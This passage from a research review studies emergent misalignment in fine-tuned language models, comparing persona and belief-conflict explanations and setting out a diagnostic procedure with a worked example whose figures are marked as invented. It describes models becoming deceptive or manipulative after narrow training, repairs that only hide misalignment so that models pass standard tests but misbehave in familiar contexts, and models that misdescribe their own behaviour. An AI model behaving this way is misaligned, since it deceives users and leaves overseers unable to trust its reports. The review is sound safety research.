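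The persona account can also explain the effect of framing. A model told to answer incorrectly and hide it wrote the instructed answers, while a model told that the claim was true wrote the immersive ones. Any traces of these attitudes remain in the answers after the prompts are removed. In a direct comparison of the two framings, the instructed answers scored higher on sycophancy for all seven facts examined, and clearly higher on dishonesty for four facts and on manipulativeness for three. These differences are small, and the researchers say they can't tell whether the sycophancy score reflects the misalignment or just the way they instructed the model. Still, the two framings differ in how sincere the speaker seems as well as in what the trained model believes.

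Dubiński and colleagues' trivia experiment is harder for the persona account to explain. They trained models with a prompt stating that the model gives obviously incorrect answers to trivia but handles everything else truthfully and helpfully. This gives an honest assistant a reason for the wrong answers, and the trained models looked aligned without the prompt. But when the prompt was present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to between 11.6% and 21.6% of unrelated questions, depending on which model had written the training answers. The conflict account fits somewhat better, because misalignment appeared in the context where the model had learned to assert falsehoods. Alternatively, the prompt might have removed only part of the evidence that the speaker was dishonest.

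Both accounts require the model to recognise the training answers as false. On the persona account, this recognition matters during training, when the false answers are evidence about the speaker, whereas on the conflict account the disbelief must continue to matter afterwards. Researchers could test this by taking a model misaligned by the instructed Brexit answers and training it further on synthetic documents that take a Remain victory for granted, until its surviving belief in the real result fell below zero. If the conflict causes the misalignment, it should fade as the model comes to believe what it says. If the model has adopted a dishonest persona, a new belief about Brexit should not make it honest. Further training on harmless data can itself restore alignment, so a control model would need to be trained on the same number of documents about an unrelated subject.

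## Comparing the cases and diagnosing a changed model

Each row of the table is a kind of training, and each column is a test of whether the model treats the new claim as true. A dash means no measurement is known.

| Training | Asserts the claim | Defends it | Reasons from it | Represents it as true | Keeps it in another persona or format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | More errors, especially when the user suggests one | – | – | – | Partly: errors vary with the user's mood and opinion |
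| One author's style (EDITORS) | Recalls facts from the training passages | – | – | – | – |
| Synthetic documents | Yes | Mostly, less for egregious claims | Mostly | Yes for some plausible events, mixed for egregious claims | Yes in chat and code; other personas – |
| First-person reactions | 31–41% of choices (chance is 17%) | – | Partly: more "I don't know" answers | – | 44–88% of the shift remains |
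| Historical figure, ordinary fine-tuning | Yes, in character | 14% | 35% | Barely (+0.05) | – |
| Historical figure, Open Character Training | Yes, in character | 62% | 70% | Partly (+0.12 relative to other falsehoods) | The manner persists; claims – |
| Old bird names | In some models | – | – | – | – |
| Harmful advice or insecure code | 1–50% of open answers, depending on the model | 56% | 82% | Partly for atrocity denial (+0.29), not for simple errors | More often in the training format |
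| Harmless false answers | Yes | – | – | Depends on how the training answers present the claim | Multiple choice still favours the truth |

A model's asserting a claim is weak evidence of what has changed, because almost every kind of training makes some models do so. Challenges and reasoning tasks separate ordinary persona training from the deeper methods more clearly. The percentages come from different claims, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. For comparison, the unmodified models that Sturgeon and colleagues tested defended at most 3% of false claims in any category and reasoned from at most 13%.

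The last column would be the most useful for telling a persona from a belief, but it has some of the largest gaps. Filling them would mostly require new prompts for existing models.

### Do misaligned models accept falsehoods?

Sturgeon and colleagues found that misaligned models represent some falsehoods as truer than before. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found the most misalignment in models that still represented the truth. The two teams scored different statements, so the apparent conflict between their findings may not be real.

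Sturgeon and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, then scored claims about history, crime, AI and other subjects. None of their 13 categories is about medicine, though one covers the benefits of meditation and gratitude. Their results show what happened to claims that weren't in the training data, but not whether the models accepted the advice. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues scored the fact their training contradicted, such as the Brexit result. They didn't test whether a model misaligned in this way also gives higher scores to atrocity denial.

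The measures differ too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true version of a claim scores 1 before and after training, while the false version rises from 0 to 0.3. Sturgeon and colleagues would correctly report a lift of 0.3, about what they found for atrocity denial, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues would correctly report that the true version still scores much higher.

The trends are harder to reconcile. In Llama 3.3 70B, the lift for denial of atrocities and praise of perpetrators averaged +0.21 after 4,000 examples of bad medical advice and +0.28 after 7,049. It reached +0.51 in a model that was trained on three harmful datasets and gave misaligned answers 38% of the time. Acceptance of falsehoods thus rose with misalignment in these models, whereas it fell with misalignment across the 12 flipped facts. But more training could increase both misalignment and lift without either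 causing the other, and the scores of ordinary falsehoods also rose in the most heavily trained models. The probe results from the experiment with graded errors also support Sturgeon and colleagues, because right and wrong answers were hardest to separate in the most misaligned models.

The measured size of these effects can depend considerably on the probe. In Qwen 3 8B, the lift for atrocity denial was +0.16 with a refitted probe and +0.52 with the original model's probe. A fair comparison of the two studies would need to use the same probes on the same statements.

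The training data may matter most. Bad medical advice is harmful as well as false, so it could teach a model something about cruelty that a false Brexit result could not. Both findings could hold in the same model. It might represent the claim that antibiotics cure flu as false, recommend them anyway, and represent atrocity denial as somewhat truer because denial fits the role of malicious adviser it has learned.

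The proposed causes conflict more sharply. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that harmful training moves a model towards a different worldview, while Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that misalignment comes from asserting what the model disbelieves. To decide between them, researchers could teach a model to believe a set of false medical claims before training it on answers based on them. They would train one copy on synthetic documents that treat the claims as established, until it passed the tests of belief, and another copy on the same number of documents about an unrelated subject. They would then train both copies on the same answers. Some of the claims would be harmless, such as a wrong number of bones in the hand, and others would lead to dangerous advice.

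| False claims | Does the model already believe them? | Prediction if disbelief is the cause | Prediction if harmful data changes the worldview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Misaligned | Little change |
| Harmless | Yes | Aligned | Little change |
| Harmful | No | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Harmful | Yes | Aligned | Misaligned |

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues have in effect run the experiment in the first row and found misalignment, so harmful data can't be the only cause. The experiment in the last row would be decisive for harmful advice. A persona account also predicts alignment there, because a sincere mistake is poor evidence of malice. The result could therefore count against the worldview explanation, but it wouldn't show whether disbelief acts directly or by suggesting that the speaker is dishonest.

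### Start with a matched control

A developer who wants to diagnose a changed model needs to compare it with the original model and with a control trained on the same prompts but with correct, harmless answers. Any difference between the changed model and the control should then come from the training answers.

Domingues and colleagues built this comparison into EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment from November 2026. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment, 12 of which had a control with the same prompts. They then scored eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on 3,202 test items, leaving out any item on the subject of the training. For each behaviour they computed

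Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate before training and r′ the rate after. The denominator allows for behaviours that were already common. If deception rises from 70% to 82%, then Δ = 0.12/0.30 = 0.4, because the rate had only 30 points left to rise.

Δ averaged 0.23 after harmful training and −0.02 for the matched controls. But training on secure code, one of the controls, gave a Δ of 0.28 in Ministral-3-14B, while no other control exceeded 0.09. Secure code was also the only control that didn't reuse the harmful dataset's prompts, so some of the apparent effect of insecure code in that model may come from training on code of any kind.

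The benchmark also detects changes that the usual questions miss. After training on insecure code, the eight models averaged a misalignment rate of about zero on eight standard questions from Betley and colleagues, but their average Δ for discrimination was 0.18. However, EMERGE measures only conduct, so it can show that training on harmful answers made a model deceptive, but not whether the model learned a role or came to accept false claims.

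### Finding out what the model was trained on

A developer who downloads a fine-tuned model may not know its training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a way to recover the subject by comparing the model with its original. They ran both models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

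δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

Here hⱼ is the middle layer's activation at token j. They converted each δⱼ into a list of related words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated prompts. With δⱼ added, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

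The researchers gave these results to an AI agent that had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but didn't have the results. The traces seem to come from overfitting to a subject that all the training examples share.

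A clear trace shows what the training was about, but not whether the model believes what it learned. The trace contains cake recipes whether the model believes a false baking temperature or only writes like a cookbook. A missing trace is also weak evidence, because mixing ordinary web text into the training data mostly removes the trace. When the researchers mixed in one web page for each training document, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. Slocum and colleagues used the same proportion in their main experiments, so a model could hold an implanted belief and show little trace of it.

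### Why the model's own account is weak evidence

A model may not be a reliable source on how it has changed. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict their behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The predictions barely correlated with the measured behaviour (+0.04). Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave +0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave +0.35.

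The models therefore seem to have described how AI assistants usually behave. Their estimates of the rate of harmful behaviour were also about 15 percentage points lower when the question was about "you" than when it was about a generic agent. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour taught it to make some narrow predictions, but also changed that behaviour, so the model partly described how it behaved before the fine-tuning.

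A model trained on bad medical advice may say "I would never recommend a dangerous treatment" because assistants generally say that, so "Do antibiotics cure flu?" is a better question than "Has your view of antibiotics changed?" The main experiment used general-purpose assistants, and a model with a strong new habit might describe that habit more accurately. The description would be a useful lead, but the developer would still have to test it.

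### The tests in order

The early tests are cheap and may settle the matter before the developer needs access to activations.

1. **Judge the content without the style.** Rewrite the answers as neutral statements, check that the rewriting kept their claims, and have judge models from different families score them. If the false or harmful content was only apparent, it disappears here, and the change is one of style. People should check some of the scores. In EMERGE, the two judges' agreement with a human annotator on deception was only 0.44 and 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures rest on few items, but deception was also the behaviour that changed most.

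2. **Test for lost capability.** If the changed model does as well as the control, lost ability can't explain widespread errors. EMERGE flags any drop of more than five points that accompanies more misalignment. Knowledge tests alone are not enough. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that models trained on false claims about Brexit and German cannabis law kept their general-knowledge scores, but followed instructions five to eight points less well than models trained on the true versions.

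3. **Ask outside the persona and the training format.** Request a textbook entry, a multiple-choice answer or a reply from another character, and check that the persona's other traits have gone. If the false claim goes with them, a general change of belief is unlikely.

4. **Challenge false and true claims in the same words.** If the model gives up the false claims but keeps the true ones, it doesn't hold the false ones as firm beliefs. If it defends both equally, the false claim is more than a repeated phrase, though a stubborn character could produce the same result.

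5. **Test distant inferences.** Set tasks in which the claim matters but which look nothing like the training data. Success rules out rote repetition. Failure counts against belief only if the model can use a comparable true fact in the same kind of task.

6. **Compare log-probabilities.** Use pairs of sentences that differ only in the claim, in several voices. This shows whether a change is too small to appear in sampled answers, and whether it belongs to one voice. If the test uses one-word answers, half the false claims should call for "yes" and half for "no", in case the model has learned to give one answer every time, as two of Jayabahu's models did with rivals.

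7. **Apply three truth probes.** Use a frozen probe, a refitted one, and a mixed-context probe trained on true and false statements both in and out of the persona. In four of Jayabahu's reward-trained models, the mixed-context direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to 0.59 with the one fitted on honest contexts, so it is far from a minor correction. If all three probes show a lift and unrelated falsehoods stay put, a changed scale or a rotated truth direction is an unlikely explanation. The developer should also score the original model while it plays the same persona, to see how much lift a role alone can produce.

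Even a positive result on every test leaves some doubt, because probes don't show that the model uses the representation they detect.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a developer has trained an assistant on 7,000 pieces of bad medical advice. The assistant now tells a user with flu to finish leftover antibiotics, and it sometimes gives hostile answers about other subjects. The developer tests it on 100 false medical claims, including "antibiotics cure flu". All the numbers are invented.

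| Test | Original | Control | Changed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False medical claims after neutral rewriting | 8% | 7% | 71% |
| 1. Harmful answers on other subjects | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| 2. Correct answers in a medical multiple-choice exam | 82% | 83% | 79% |
| 2. Instructions followed | 80% | 79% | 78% |
| 3. False medical claims in textbook entries | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| 4. False claims defended / true claims defended | 4% / 85% | 4% / 84% | 45% / 30% |
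| 5. Practical tasks that use the false claim | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| 6. Log-odds of false over true: advice / textbook | −6.0 / −6.0 | −6.1 / −6.0 | +2.0 / −5.6 |
| 7. Lift for medical claims: frozen / refitted / mixed | – | +0.01 / +0.01 / +0.02 | +0.06 / +0.03 / +0.04 |
| 7. Lift for atrocity denial: frozen / refitted / mixed | – | +0.02 / +0.01 / +0.01 | +0.40 / +0.25 / +0.12 |

The false claims remain after the answers are rewritten in a neutral style, so the model has changed more than its style. The exam score fell by three points while false claims in written answers rose by 63, so lost knowledge explains little of the change.

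The textbook entries point to a persona. Suppose a bad adviser would make the false claim 95% of the time and the ordinary assistant 8% of the time. If w is the weight on the bad adviser, then in medical advice

0.95w + 0.08(1 − w) = 0.71

which gives w ≈ 0.72. The same calculation for textbook entries, with 0.10 on the right, gives w ≈ 0.02. A change in the persona's weight can therefore account for both rates without any change in what the ordinary assistant believes.

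The changed model defends 45% of false claims but only 30% of true ones. As with the misaligned Llama, this pattern is more consistent with a character who gives bad answers than with a changed belief, although the 45% alone would look like evidence of belief.

To test a distant inference, the developer asks for code that simulates a flu epidemic in which a third of patients take antibiotics. A model that believed the false claim would write code that shortens those patients' illness. The changed model uses the claim in only 9% of such tasks. The log-probabilities are consistent with this result. Relative to the true sentences, the false ones became about 3,000 (e⁸) times more probable in advice but only about 1.5 (e⁰·⁴) times more probable in textbook prose.

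The probes show almost no lift for the medical claims. Their results differ for atrocity denial, where the mixed-context probe shows the smallest lift. When the developer then prompts the original model to play a malicious adviser, the same probe gives +0.10, so most of the remaining lift could come from the role.

The diagnosis is a changed persona that appears mainly when the model gives advice. The model's medical beliefs are largely intact, and there is no good evidence that its beliefs about history have changed. The diagnosis would have been a changed belief if the false claims had appeared in 65% of textbook entries and 60% of the practical tasks, and all three probes had shown a medical lift of about +0.6.

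### Choosing a repair

If only the style has changed and an instruction to write plainly isn't enough, the developer can briefly train the model on answers with the same content in the desired voice, then repeat the factual tests to check that nothing else changed.

The developer of the invented model should first try training it on a small set of correct, careful answers, since a similar repair worked on OpenAI's insecure-code model. But Domingues and colleagues note that some repairs only hide misalignment: the model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when a prompt resembles the training context. The developer therefore has to repeat the tests with both general questions and medical questions in the original format.

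A changed belief needs more care. If removing the adapter would undo too much useful training, the model needs training on the true claim. But a model trained only to recite a correction it disbelieves might become misaligned for the same reason as one trained to recite falsehoods.

The results of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues support using examples that describe a world where the claim is true, including its consequences. For antibiotics and flu, these could include pharmacy guidelines, laboratory reports and epidemic models as well as direct answers. Nobody seems to have tested this as a repair. The developer should check the result with the epidemic simulation, because a model can learn to state the correction and still write code that treats antibiotics as a cure.
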